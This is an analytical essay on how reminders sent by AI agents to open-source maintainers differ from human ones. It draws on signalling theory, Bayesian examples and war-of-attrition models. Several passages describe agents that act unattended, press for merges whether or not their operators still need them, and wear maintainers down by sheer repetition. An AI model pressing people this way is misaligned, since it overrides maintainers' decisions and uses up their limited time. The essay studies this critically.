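# Why the same persistence means something different from an AI agent than from a human contributor

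## What a follow-up is for, and what an agent changes

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. The Linux kernel, which runs on most of the world's servers, is a famous example, but small libraries that one person looks after in the evenings are far more typical. Every project has maintainers, often volunteers, who decide what enters the code and answer outsiders. An outsider who wants something from a project has to ask for it, and can ask again if nobody replies. Asking again takes a person some time and is a little embarrassing, so most people do it rarely, and only about things they care about. An AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools in a loop, can send reminders to many projects at once with almost no effort. This raises the question of whether a maintainer should read the same reminder differently when an agent sends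 it, and whether agents need tighter limits on sending reminders.

### How a request reaches a decision

Outsiders' requests mostly take one of two forms. An issue is a public post that describes a bug or a wish. GitHub, which hosts the largest collection of open-source projects, defines a pull request (PR) in *Pull requests* as a proposal to merge a code change into a project. In GitHub's *Contributing to open source*, the contributor makes a personal copy of the code, changes the copy and opens a pull request against the original. A maintainer reads the change and merges it, closes it or requests revisions. The contributor revises and the maintainer rereads until the change is good enough or somebody gives up. Kernel developers do the same by email, posting their changes ("patches") to public mailing lists.

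Projects have few people to answer follow-ups. *Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests* (Khatoonabadi, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) covers 20 of the most popular projects on GitHub and counts as a maintainer anyone who had ever used a privileged power, such as merging a change or closing someone else's pull request. The median project had 201 maintainers and 3,240 contributors. Godot, a game engine, had 63 maintainers for 30,886 pull requests over 106 months, or close to 300 a month. These figures date from December 2022, before agents were sending many pull requests, and come from some of the best-staffed projects. Many other projects have less help. In a 2024 survey by the software company Tidelift, cited in Piechowski's *How to Be a Good Open Source Maintainer*, 60% of 437 maintainers earned nothing for the work, and 61% of those unpaid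 maintainers had no co-maintainer.

Silence is therefore common, and it was common before AI. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub* (2023) found that a third of issues in academic researchers' repositories got no response from anyone. Fewer than half got one from the repository's owner, who often took more than three weeks. Academic code is probably quieter than most, since its authors move on to the next paper. Large projects appear to respond much faster, partly because bots send many of the quickest responses. Piechowski reports a study of 111,094 pull requests in which just over 80% had a first response within a day, but bots sent about 70% of the responses that arrived in the first ten minutes.

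An outsider who gets no answer cannot tell whether the maintainer missed the message, has it in a queue or has decided against it without saying so. Khatoonabadi and colleagues note that contributors often take delay for negligence and become more likely to abandon the work. Maintainers can also reject work without explanation. Piechowski describes a maintainer who closed three pull requests from one outsider within three seconds, without commenting on any of them. Someone asked why, and nobody has replied.

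### Asking again

Some projects have written down their norms for following up. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a contributor should expect comments on a patch within two to three weeks, and should wait at least one week before resubmitting it or reminding the reviewers. The wait should be longer at busy times, such as the two weeks in each release cycle when maintainers send new work to Linus Torvalds. After a couple of weeks, the contributor may send the same patch again with the word RESEND in the subject line. A revised patch must not use that label, so reviewers who see it know the patch hasn't changed.

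Until 2023 the text gave a shorter expected wait for comments, "within a week or so". Brown (2023), in *[PATCH] docs*, proposed the longer figure because fast replies were far from standard across the kernel and the old wording raised unrealistic hopes. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted the change and wondered about adding more specific guidance for each area. Brown was doubtful, because a more explicit promise is more likely to leave someone disappointed.

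The schedule for bug reports is more detailed. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reporting issues* recommends waiting two weeks, or preferably three, before sending a friendly reminder that asks whether the maintainer needs anything else. If there is still no reaction after three more weeks, the reporter should first consider whether the report itself is the problem, show it to someone experienced and perhaps write a better one. The reporter should send a second reminder only after that, and it should ask why the report got no replies. After another week of silence, the reporter may turn to a more senior maintainer, which means escalating six or seven weeks after the report at the earliest.

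Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?* allows a polite reminder after a week and lets the contributor tag a particular reviewer by name, while GitHub recommends waiting for weeks and tagging nobody. Open Source Guides also warns that a contributor whose reminder gets no reply may never get one, and might do better on another project. All this advice assumes a sender who gets discouraged, and much of it is meant to keep people from giving up too early.

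A follow-up is any further message on a matter already raised. Its simplest use is to recover a lost message. Petkov (2020), in *[PATCH] Documentation/submitting-patches* opened an email thread with Corbet that ran into the next year. On 13 April 2021 Corbet accepted Petkov's patch adding the RESEND advice to the kernel's documentation. Two days later Petkov sent a long draft handbook and asked whether any of it belonged in the general documentation too. When no answer came, Petkov asked again on 31 May, in a one-line message that made no argument. Corbet (2021) replied the next day, apologised for having missed that there was anything to respond to, and told Petkov to go ahead.

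A bare reminder is of little use, though, where messages rarely get lost. Kernel networking developers keep a public queue showing the state of every patch, and according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Networking subsystem (netdev)*, there is close to zero chance that they have missed a patch listed there as active. The same document calls an email containing only "ping" or "bump" rude. A contributor who is stuck should instead give a best guess at what is holding things up and ask whether it is right. Such a follow-up adds facts, as does a new test result or a way to reproduce the bug.

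Follow-ups also show continued need. The kernel's advice on bug reports is to send the second reminder just after the first test version of a new release, when the reporter should retest anyway. The reminder then shows that the bug is still there and that somebody still cares about it. For a pull request, a reminder suggests that the contributor will be around to answer a review, which matters to maintainers. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, the PyTorch developer ezyang writes that the worst outcome of a review is to put in the effort and then hear nothing more.

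Finally, a follow-up can contest a mistake. The Linux kernel documentation's *Followthrough* advises contributors who think a reviewer has misread the code to explain what it really does. If the explanation doesn't persuade the reviewer, and especially if other developers agree with the reviewer, the contributor should reconsider. Appealing to a more senior developer is a last resort, and reposting the code without answering the earlier comments will probably get nowhere. On this advice, a follow-up contests a decision if it gives a reason; otherwise it is pressure, which works by making it harder to keep refusing.

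Most of these functions do not depend on who sends the message. An agent can point out a lost email, supply a failing test or raise a sound objection to a review as usefully as a person can. Showing continued need does depend on the sender, because the maintainer infers that need from the fact that somebody bothered to write.

### Who is writing

Garbutt (2026), in *Humanity in Open Source*, describes where agents' lower-quality requests tend to come from. Garbutt helps run several JavaScript projects and uses the AI model Claude almost daily. Some requests come from an agent that runs into a bug or a missing feature in a library while working on something else, and automatically opens an issue or pull request there. Others come from agents whose users told them to find open-source projects to contribute to, or from agents that pick issues and submit changes to collect rewards from a bounty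 programme for agents. Only the first kind of request reflects a need of the operator (the person or organisation that set the agent running), and even that need may be gone by the following week if the agent has found a way around the problem.

Code review rose from 22% of Garbutt's activity on GitHub in 2025 to 43% in 2026, partly because Garbutt had taken on more projects. Pull requests rose in all five projects that Garbutt tabulates. Astro, a web framework, received 1,314 in the whole of 2025 and 1,871 in the first half of 2026. Garbutt concedes that there is no reliable way to know how many of the pull requests came from agents acting alone.

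The meaning of a follow-up depends on how much of a person's attention went into sending it, and senders fall into three groups by that measure. The first includes people working unaided, who read the maintainer's reply, or notice that none came, and write the next message by hand. It also includes people who let an agent investigate the problem or write the code but who read the result and answer reviewers themselves. Garbutt calls such work agent-assisted and finds it usually good.

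Another is a person who relays messages between the reviewer and an AI tool. The development guide of Scientific Python, a community around Python's research libraries, describes users who respond to a review by typing "address the review" into their tool. This person knows the conversation is going on and spends a few seconds on each turn. The same guide mentions people who use AI to get past a language barrier or to accommodate a disability, so a pasted reply can come from somebody who cares a great deal.

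The last is an agent running without review, which opens the request and handles it alone. Garbutt writes that the person behind it "often has no idea this interaction is even happening." A line in its instructions or a scheduled job may cause such an agent to send a reminder on day eight, even if nobody has thought about the request since day one.

Maintainers cannot always tell whether a person or an agent sent a reply. Garbutt recognises agents' text by its headings and bullet points, without reading the words. But a reply that a person pasted may be identical to one that an agent posted unattended.

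### The thesis in three claims

The idea that an agent's persistence means something different comes down to three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

1. A maintainer learns less from a repeated request when an agent sends it than when a person does.
2. Agents' follow-ups cost maintainers more hours in total, even if each message takes no longer to answer.
3. An agent can win by exhaustion: the maintainer agrees because refusing yet again has become too much trouble, although no new reason has appeared.

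These claims rest on three properties of agents. The claim about information depends mostly on one of them, which is that sending a reminder takes an agent little effort. When a reminder takes effort, the people who send one are mostly those who still want the thing, but when it takes none, people who have stopped caring send them too. ezyang already applies similar reasoning to outside contributors, advising that they get one chance at a maintainer's free attention and after that must offer "some more costly signal", meaning an act that someone without a real need wouldn't find worthwhile. The claim covers only what the repetition itself conveys, so an agent's second message may still be very informative if it includes a new crash log.

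Unlimited volume means that an agent can keep following up indefinitely. Usage costs and platform limits still apply, but neither depends on whether the matter is worth another email, as a person's decision to stop does. Parallel running means that one operator can pursue many matters at once. Scientific Python's guide, which is friendly to these tools, includes a sample prompt that launches several agents to fix every reproduced bug in a project and open a separate pull request for each. The operator gives up very little by pursuing another bug this way, whereas a person would have less time for other bugs.

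Together these two properties can overload a maintainer even when everyone is polite. Suppose that rereading a request and answering a reminder takes ten minutes. If a person follows the kernel's schedule for bug reports and sends two reminders, the maintainer spends twenty minutes on them over six or seven weeks. Thirty agents following the same schedule would take up ten hours. These numbers are invented, but ezyang says of real reviews that when a pull request resurfaces after weeks, the reviewer has to load the whole thing back into memory. Whether anything like this happens depends on how often agents follow up, which has to be measured.

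The claim about exhaustion is the most serious and the easiest to doubt. A tired maintainer may give in, but may just as well close the thread, block the account or stop reading. The claim therefore needs separate evidence about what people do when someone keeps asking.

The thesis would apply even to an agent whose patches were all correct. Fabricated bug reports, like those that led the curl data-transfer project to end its bug bounty in January 2026, are a separate problem that more accurate agents would solve. The thesis also does not assume that operators act in bad faith, since many of them do not know that the exchange is taking place. Nor is a large number of contributions a problem in itself. Garbutt points to npmx, a young project that received 1,412 pull requests in its first forty days and merged 84% of them. They came from 224 people, who also left more than five thousand comments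 on each other's work.

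## Theory: what repetition tells the reader when it costs nothing

The claim that a maintainer learns less from an agent's reminder applies the economic idea of a costly signal. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, developed the idea for employers, who have to set a wage before they know how productive an applicant is. Maintainers have a similar problem with bug reports, because the person who knows how much a bug matters is usually the one asking for the fix.

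### How a cost can carry information

Spence's example has two groups of workers. A worker in Group I is worth 1 to the employer and a worker in Group II is worth 2. The employer cannot tell them apart, but can see how much education each has had, which Spence writes as y. Education makes nobody more productive in this example. It costs a worker in Group I y and a worker in Group II only y/2, counting time and psychological strain as well as money.

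Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y\*, is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Since pay rises only at y\*, every worker chooses either no education or exactly y\*. A Group I worker earns 1 without education and nets 2 − y\* with it, so they choose none if y\* is more than 1. A Group II worker nets 2 − y\*/2 with education, so they choose y\* if it is less than 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers meet it, which confirms the employer's belief. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, in which the two groups act differently and nobody has a reason to change.

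Education can distinguish the two groups only if it costs them different amounts, however high the cost is. If a level y of education cost everybody y, any threshold y\* worth meeting for one group would be worth meeting for the other. Spence shows that everyone may then keep getting educated even though it tells the employer nothing about which group they belong to. Suppose half the workers belong to each group, and the employer pays 1.5 to those who meet the threshold and 1 to those who don't. All of them meet it as long as y\* is below 0.5. If education cost nothing, everyone would meet any threshold. A project that answered only requests followed by two reminders would likewise learn nothing from the reminders once every sender had an agent to send them.

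Follow-ups differ from Spence's example in that a reminder takes about the same effort to write whether the problem is serious or trivial, and what varies is how much the sender gains from an answer. The argument still holds because it depends only on the effort relative to the gain. Suppose that maintainers answer after the second reminder. An answer is worth 200 minutes of effort to somebody whose server keeps crashing, and 20 minutes to somebody who has noticed a misaligned button. If a reminder takes the equivalent of 15 minutes of effort, counting the embarrassment, two take 30, so only the first person sends both.

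If an agent cuts the time a reminder takes to three seconds, both people have it send two. The owner of the server still cares ten times as much, but a maintainer could tell that from the number of reminders only by waiting for more than 400 of them. If reminders took no time or effort, no number would be enough. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) describes the same threat to job applications, where writing used to be a useful signal because it took effort. The open-source maintainer Andrew Lamb has also remarked that effort was evidence of commitment.

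AI can even reverse the signal over some range. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants of high and low ability who can pay for AI help with a written application. Low-ability applicants save more effort by using AI, and they start using it at a lower level of application quality. Over some range, a slightly better application is therefore easier for a weak applicant with AI than for a strong one who writes by hand, so a small improvement no longer proves ability. Strong applicants must either put in much more effort to produce something much better or send the same thing as everybody else. Similarly, a third reminder may take less effort for a casual user with an agent than for someone in real trouble who writes every message personally.

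AI does not have to weaken a signal, though. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright write in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that the result depends on who benefits most from the tool. In an interview of the same name with Benzell and Fradkin, Cowgill said that trained artists can describe what they want from an image generator better than amateurs can, so letting both use one may make the difference in skill easier to see. Cowgill also suspected that AI weakens tests most when many people can get close to the maximum. A bare reminder is an extreme case, since nobody can write "any news on this?" much better than anybody else.

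### When free messages still inform

People often learn from messages that take no money or effort to send, so a reader may still learn something from effortless repetition. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" when the receiver also cannot check them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when the receiver can believe them, using the example of a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. Rayco is hiring Sally, who knows her own ability. If she would be bored in a job that is too easy and miserable in one that is too hard, she benefits from telling the truth, so Rayco can believe her.

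If the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, Rayco learns nothing about her ability from what she says. Rayco does best to ignore her claim and, given the payoffs in the example, offer her the undemanding job. Sally also loses if she is able, because she has no free way to show it. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, states the general rule that free messages cannot change what the receiver does if every kind of sender prefers the same response.

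Most real cases lie in between, and Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the sender then reports only a range in which the truth lies. The ranges can be finer when the two sides want more similar things. Suppose a bug's urgency is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each reporter wants the maintainer to treat the bug as 0.1 more urgent than it is. Suppose also that both sides mind an error in proportion to its square. Precise numbers would be useless, because every reporter would add a bit, but two words can still convey information. "Minor" comes to mean anything below 0.3 and "serious" anything above it, and the maintainer treats each bug as if it were in the middle of its range, at 0.15 or 0.65. A reporter whose bug is exactly at 0.3 would like it treated as 0.4, which is equally far from both, so nobody on either side of the line gains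 by switching words. Two words are the most that this conflict of interest allows, and if reporters wanted to exaggerate by more than 0.25, even two would stop working.

Some follow-ups resemble the case in which Sally tells the truth. A reporter who writes that the latest release fixed the problem and that the maintainer can close the report has no reason to lie, and an agent can send that message as credibly as a person. A reminder on a pull request is closer to the case of the better-paid job. If reminders move a request up the queue, everyone with a request wants to send one, including the bounty-seeking agents Garbutt describes. An agent told to keep going until the maintainer merges the change will press for a merge whether or not its operator still needs it, while an agent told to check whether the operator still needs the change may well report that the need has gone.

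Maintainers could also ignore all reminders, and senders would then have no reason to make them meaningful. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it always exists when messages take no effort to send. Farrell and Rabin regard it as absurd where interests align, because people normally start from what words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. A maintainer can do that with any message that has some content. A bare reminder has hardly any, so when a person sent one, it conveyed information mostly through the effort of sending it.

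### Two follow-ups and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large the loss can be. In a hypothetical project, 30% of bug reports matter, meaning that a maintainer would be glad to have looked into them. People follow up twice on 60% of the reports that matter and on 10% of the others. Out of 100 reports, 18 of the 30 that matter get two follow-ups, as do 7 of the other 70. So 18 of the 25 reports with two follow-ups matter, or 72%. Only 12 of the 75 reports without two follow-ups matter, or 16%, so the lack of a second follow-up is informative too.

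| Who follows up twice | On reports that matter | On other reports | Chance that a report with two follow-ups matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| An agent that always does | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| An agent that nearly always does | 95% | 90% | 31% |

If an agent follows up on everything, the maintainer's estimate that a report matters stays at 30%. If it follows up on 95% of the reports that matter and 90% of the others, a follow-up raises the estimate to about 31%. The increase depends on the ratio between the two rates, known as the likelihood ratio, and not on how frequent follow-ups are overall. The ratio is 6 for people (60% to 10%) and about 1.06 for the second agent (95% to 90%). People who followed up on 6% of the reports that matter and 1% of the rest would produce the same 72%. An agent's reminders are uninformative because it sends them whether or not the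 report matters, not simply because it sends a lot of them.

Extra reminders don't make up the difference either. If the second agent decided afresh each time, at the same rates, it would need about 33 rounds of two follow-ups to get from 30% to the 72% that people reach in one round. But a scheduled job sends its second round for the same reason as its first, so the maintainer learns nothing new from the second round.

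People also lose credibility when the maintainer can't tell who is writing. Suppose that half the reports come from people and half from agents that always follow up, and that 30% of the reports from each group matter. A report with two follow-ups then has a 38% chance of mattering. A person who follows up twice gets little more than half the credibility they had when only people sent reports, even though they are behaving the same way.

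A maintainer who could see which senders were agents would do better to read the two groups differently, but Spence's paper gives a reason for caution. It distinguishes signals, which people can choose, from "indices" such as sex, which it treats as fixed. In one example, men and women have identical abilities and identical costs, yet the market settles on an education threshold of 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. Able women therefore need more education to prove the same ability, and the employer's experience never contradicts either rule. Unequal treatment can persist even when the groups don't differ in ability or costs. The case against agents' reminders depends on how agents behave, and a maintainer who closed all their reports unread would never find out whether that had changed.

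### Agents that persist for a reason

An operator can make an agent's persistence depend on the facts. Suppose an agent follows up twice only if it can reproduce the bug in the project's current version, which it manages for 80% of the reports that matter and 10% of the others. If 30 out of 100 reports matter, it follows up on 24 of those and 7 of the others, so 77% of the reports it follows up on matter. That is slightly better than the people in the example, and it doesn't depend on following up taking the agent any time or effort. Under Bayes' rule, repetition is informative if the sender behaves differently when a report matters than when it doesn't, and an instruction can produce that difference even when following up is effortless.

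But the maintainer cannot see the instruction. If one agent in ten follows it and the other nine always follow up, the chance that a report with two follow-ups matters falls back to 32%. The careful agent can't fix this by writing that it follows up only on bugs it has reproduced, since any operator can have an agent add that sentence. If following up took effort, that would discourage even senders willing to mislead, whereas an instruction restrains only those who choose to adopt it.

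The careful agent can instead attach the reproduction. Sobel calls this verifiable information, meaning a message that only someone in the right position can send, and gives the example of a pianist who proves their skill by playing. Such evidence persuades without wasting resources. It can also make silence revealing. People with the best evidence show it, those with the next best follow so that nobody mistakes them for the rest, and eventually readers can infer that anyone who shows nothing has no good evidence. Agents could speed this up by making real bugs easier to reproduce. But some serious bugs appear only on particular hardware or once in a thousand runs, and a maintainer who took a missing reproduction as proof that there was no bug would dismiss those too.

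Code reviewers already ask for evidence of this kind. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests written largely by AI. In written answers, some respondents wanted notes on how to reproduce a problem, or tests that fail before the change and pass after it. In the survey, 56.9% said they required a clear description or statement of intent before reviewing one of these pull requests.

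The same survey hints at what happens when evidence is hard to supply. Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automated tests passed. The gap between human and AI authors was widest for refactoring (restructuring code without altering what it does), which 52.3% were likely to accept from a human and 19.7% from an AI. Passing tests do not rule out a subtle change in behaviour, so the reviewer has to rely more on the author. Rahman and colleagues caution that the gap probably overstates the effect of authorship, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about human explanation. The questions were also about proposed changes, and respondents might judge reminders differently.

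New evidence in a follow-up should therefore count in full, whoever sends it, if somebody can check it. An agent can invent a crash log, so one pasted into a comment is only text until somebody checks it. Vaccari's model includes a second signal that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. With enough of this evidence, strong applicants can set themselves apart however good the writing tools become. The model also limits how much of it each applicant can supply. Open-source projects have a similar limit because maintainers have only so many hours to run other people's tests.

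### What an operator's spending shows

Whether an operator's payment for an agent is a signal in Spence's sense depends on what the payment is for. Vaccari distinguishes a membership fee, which affects whether people use AI at all, from a price per use, which affects how much they use it. An operator on a flat subscription has shown a willingness to pay for an agent, but the next reminder costs nothing extra, and the fee covers every project the agent contacts. Even where operators pay per use, a short message costs about the same whether or not the bug matters. That price can distinguish important bugs from trivial ones only if it is high enough to deter people with trivial bugs.

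Attention is a better candidate, because an operator who spends an hour on one bug cannot spend it on another, but the maintainer has to be able to see it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* lists professional responses to feedback and signs that a person has adapted the generated code among the things reviewers look for in newcomers' work. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) proposes small "proof-of-engagement" gates that contributors would pass before a maintainer spends time on them. It also notes that if AI tools judge the engagement, other AI tools may be able to fake it as easily as they produce the contributions. ezyang's advice to ask for a signal that takes more effort has the same problem whenever an agent can supply the signal.

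An operator's reputation can sometimes substitute for the cost of a signal. Spence limited the model to people who enter the market so rarely that building a reputation isn't worthwhile, and saw the cost of a signal as a substitute for reputation. A regular contributor who lets an agent send pointless reminders under their own name risks their reputation, while an operator with a disposable account risks very little. A reminder from the regular contributor's account may therefore be informative even though it took no effort.

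### What people's persistence was worth

The 72% in the example depends on people following up mainly on reports that matter, but some people are stubborn. If those with the weakest cases were the least willing to let go, and people followed up twice on 30% of the reports that matter but on 60% of the others, two follow-ups would lower the probability that a report matters from 30% to about 18%. Reminders after silence are probably more informative than reminders after a clear refusal, since someone who has been refused already knows what the maintainer thinks. The theory can't establish how closely human persistence tracks importance in open source.

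A more basic limit is that effort shows how much someone wants something, not whether they should get it. Someone trying to get malicious code into a widely used library may value success more than any honest contributor does, and will send as many follow-ups as it takes. By Spence's logic, that person's persistence looks the same as that of the owner of the crashing server.

The old signal also missed some reports that matter. In the example, 12 of the 30 never get two follow-ups, perhaps because the reporter was shy, busy or writing in a foreign language. An agent could follow up on their behalf. Spence found that signalling can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers belong to each group, even the productive ones keep less after paying for their education than the flat wage of 1.5 they would earn if nobody could signal. Reminders from agents save people the effort they used to spend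 only on proving that they cared, which counts in the agents' favour.

In exchange, maintainers do lose the information in the act of following up, but they keep the information in the messages. Bayes' rule separates the two. A maintainer can write the 30% as odds of 3 to 7, then multiply them by one likelihood ratio for the act of following up twice and another for what the messages contain. (This assumes that, among reports of equal merit, those with good evidence are no more likely to get follow-ups.) Suppose the messages include a failing test that the maintainer has run, and such tests turn up ten times as often for reports that matter. If the reporter is an agent that always follows up, the act contributes a factor of 1 and the test a factor of 10, which gives odds of 30 to 7, or 81%. If the reporter is a person, the act contributes a factor of 6 instead of 1, and the result is 96%.

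## Theory: how free repetition wears down the person who must answer

A reminder that tells a maintainer nothing new still takes time to answer. If the maintainer has already refused the request, they have to refuse again or give in. Biologists and economists have studied contests like this, in which neither side offers anything new and whoever keeps going longer wins.

### The war of attrition

In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) explained how two animals can settle a dispute over food or territory by display alone. Displaying takes time and energy, and both animals display for the same length of time because the contest ends when one leaves. If the prize is worth v and each animal has spent m by then, the winner gets v − m and the loser gets −m. Game theorists now call this model the war of attrition.

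A refused request can work the same way. Suppose each round takes the maintainer 5 minutes, and avoiding an unwanted change is worth 60 minutes to them. A maintainer willing to spend all 60 gives in after 12 rounds. A person who spends 10 minutes on each round, for a gain also worth 60 minutes, stops after 6, so the refusal stands. An agent that needs three seconds a round could send 1,200 messages before using up 60 minutes, and nobody is counting its time anyway, so it never has to stop before the maintainer does.

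Whether repetition wears a maintainer down depends on how much time refusing saves. If a new feature would take 50 hours to look after, the maintainer could answer 600 requests at five minutes each before refusing took more time than agreeing. At one request a week, that would take more than eleven years. Repetition is more likely to wear down a maintainer who is refusing something small, such as reopening an issue or adding a minor option.

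A fixed budget is also a simplification. After eleven rounds, the next answer still takes 5 minutes and holding out is still worth 60, so the time already spent is no reason to give in. Levin (2004) points out in *Wars of Attrition* that a player certain to quit at a known time would lose, and would do better to quit at the start. Maynard Smith found that no fixed limit can last in a population. If every animal stopped after spending 40 minutes on a prize worth 60, one willing to spend 41 would win every time. The stable strategy is an unpredictable limit, where the probability of holding out beyond m minutes for a prize worth v minutes is e^(−m/v). For a prize worth 60 minutes, that means a 37% chance of lasting beyond 60 minutes and a 14% chance beyond 120.

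Most refused requests never turn into a contest, though, and Maynard Smith's paper suggests why. Animals can settle a dispute by a difference both can see, such as who arrived first, even if it doesn't affect who would win a long contest. In one experiment the paper describes, a male baboon left a female to a rival who had met her 15 minutes earlier. When the experimenter reversed the roles with another female, the rival held back. Open source has a similar convention that the maintainer decides and the outsider accepts the decision.

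Such a convention lasts because defying it leaves an animal worse off. An animal that defies it meets an opponent who will display for longer than the prize is worth, so it spends effort m on its own display and still loses. If the prize is worth v and each animal arrives first half the time, one that respects the convention averages v/2 and one that ignores it averages v/2 − m/2. When persistence takes no effort, m is zero for the challenger, who then loses nothing by trying and gains whenever the other side tires first.

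### An opponent that doesn't tire

Levin shows that a player's strength depends on the ratio of benefit to cost. In the example, the ratio is 12 for the maintainer, 6 for the person and 1,200 for the agent. The basic model allows results other than the expected one, in which the maintainer outlasts the person and the agent outlasts the maintainer. In one of these other results, each side gives up at random, just often enough to make it worthwhile for the other to continue. An agent with almost no costs needs only a tiny chance of success to continue, so the maintainer would hardly ever give in. Levin finds this kind of result strange. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) shows that a range of outcomes is possible when each side knows only its own stakes. In some of them, one side almost always concedes quickly, and a visible difference that affects nobody's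 costs or gains can determine which side it is.

A small change to the model removes the ambiguity. Suppose that each side has a small probability z of being a type that never gives up. Levin then derives a single outcome, in which the weaker side often quits at the very beginning. If z is the same for both sides, the probability of that is 1 − z^(1−r), where r is the weaker side's benefit-to-cost ratio divided by the stronger side's. With z at 1%, the example gives these results:

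| Contest | Weaker side | r | Chance that the weaker side quits at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person against maintainer | Person | 6/12 = 0.5 | 90% |
| Agent against maintainer | Maintainer | 12/1,200 = 0.01 | 99% |

A reputation for firmness helps maintainers against people but hardly at all against agents. If half of all maintainers never gave in, 99% of people would quit at once instead of 90%. Of the maintainers who could give in, about 95% would still give in to an agent immediately. A person who spends ten minutes on every round needs a reasonable chance of success to continue, but an agent doesn't.

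Maynard Smith noted that it would be pointless for animals to announce how long they will persist, because they would all claim to go on forever, but a scheduled job really can. Myatt (2005) adds that the side that looks weaker beforehand almost always quits immediately, even when it values the prize more. A maintainer could therefore abandon a refusal that matters to them and give in to an operator who barely cares.

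These models assume that each side knows roughly what kind of opponent it faces and can only continue or concede. A maintainer often doesn't know whether an agent is writing, and can stop answering without conceding.

### Load without a contest

Even a maintainer who never gives in can run out of time. Suppose they have 300 minutes a week for outsiders and each reply takes 5 minutes. One person who asks every week about one thread uses 5 minutes. One operator whose agents ask every week about 40 threads uses 200 minutes, two-thirds of the time available. Each message may be polite and sensibly timed, and the maintainer may be glad to answer it, but everyone else must share the remaining 100 minutes. A second operator of the same size would bring the two operators' use to 400 minutes, 100 more than the maintainer has.

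A norm about how long to wait between reminders limits the messages in one thread but not the number of threads. People used to limit that number themselves because reminders took them time to write. If each reminder took 10 minutes, a person sending one a week in each of 40 threads would spend 400 minutes a week, more than the maintainer spends answering. An agent that needs three seconds per reminder can cover the same 40 threads in two minutes.

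Agents' pull requests often overlap, but only in a minority of projects. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), 79.4% of 33,596 pull requests from agents were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. These overlaps occurred in 40.2% of the 2,807 projects. The figures don't show how many of the overlapping pull requests belonged to the same operator.

Some projects have recognised that human effort used to regulate this traffic. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) quotes the change that introduced an AI policy at Ghostty, a terminal program. According to that change, agents eliminated the "natural effort-based backpressure" on low-effort contributions. In engineering, backpressure is the resistance by which an overloaded system slows whatever is feeding it. When people wrote contributions themselves, the effort of writing provided some of that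 resistance, however busy the maintainer was.

A heavy workload also makes a maintainer easier to wear down. Five minutes spent answering takes time from more valuable work in a busy week than in a quiet one. If the maintainer's time becomes twice as valuable and the stakes stay the same, only 6 rounds are worth answering instead of 12.

### When ten agents are one voice

When ten copies of one model report that a bug is serious, the last nine reports add little evidence, because copies given similar instructions and the same code tend to reach the same judgement for the same reasons. A maintainer might accept the extra load if the reports came from ten people who had reached that judgement independently, since their agreement would be good evidence that the bug is serious.

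A formula that Leslie Kish developed for surveys can estimate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to. If the errors of N judges have an average correlation of ρ, the group counts as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges count as ten if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if their errors are perfectly correlated. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, gave mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions to teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. Across 13 fairly small models, ρ ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. By Kish's formula, ten agreeing copies would count as between 1.07 and 1.48 independent judges, and thirty copies as no more than 1.53.

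Copies of a model tend to succeed and fail together even when they don't communicate, because some questions are easier for the model than others. Communication can strengthen this correlation. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports that on difficult arithmetic problems, 30 copies that did not see each other's answers produced about as much variety as six independent ones. When the copies could read each other's answers and revise their own, the figure fell to about 1.8. Agents that comment in a public thread can usually read the earlier comments too.

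Using different models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and found that their judgments were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. On one set of 1,000 items, the models were wrong in 9.1% of the cases where all nine agreed, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong in about 0.02%. People who judge the same sentences aren't fully independent either, but ten of them were worth about four to six independent votes. In a task closer to a maintainer's, classifying software packages, five models provided about as much information as 1.6 independent evaluations (*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, 2026).

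Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Suppose that, in the hypothetical project where 30% of bug reports matter, one agent's comment confirming a bug triples the odds that the report matters. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a 56% chance. If nine more copies of the agent would agree with the first whether or not it was right, their comments leave the chance at 56%. If three users each ran into the bug separately and each of their comments triples the odds, the chance rises to 92%. Ten such users would make it almost certain that the report matters and would also show that the bug affects at least ten people, whereas comments from ten agents that one operator told to inspect the code don't show how many people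 it affects.

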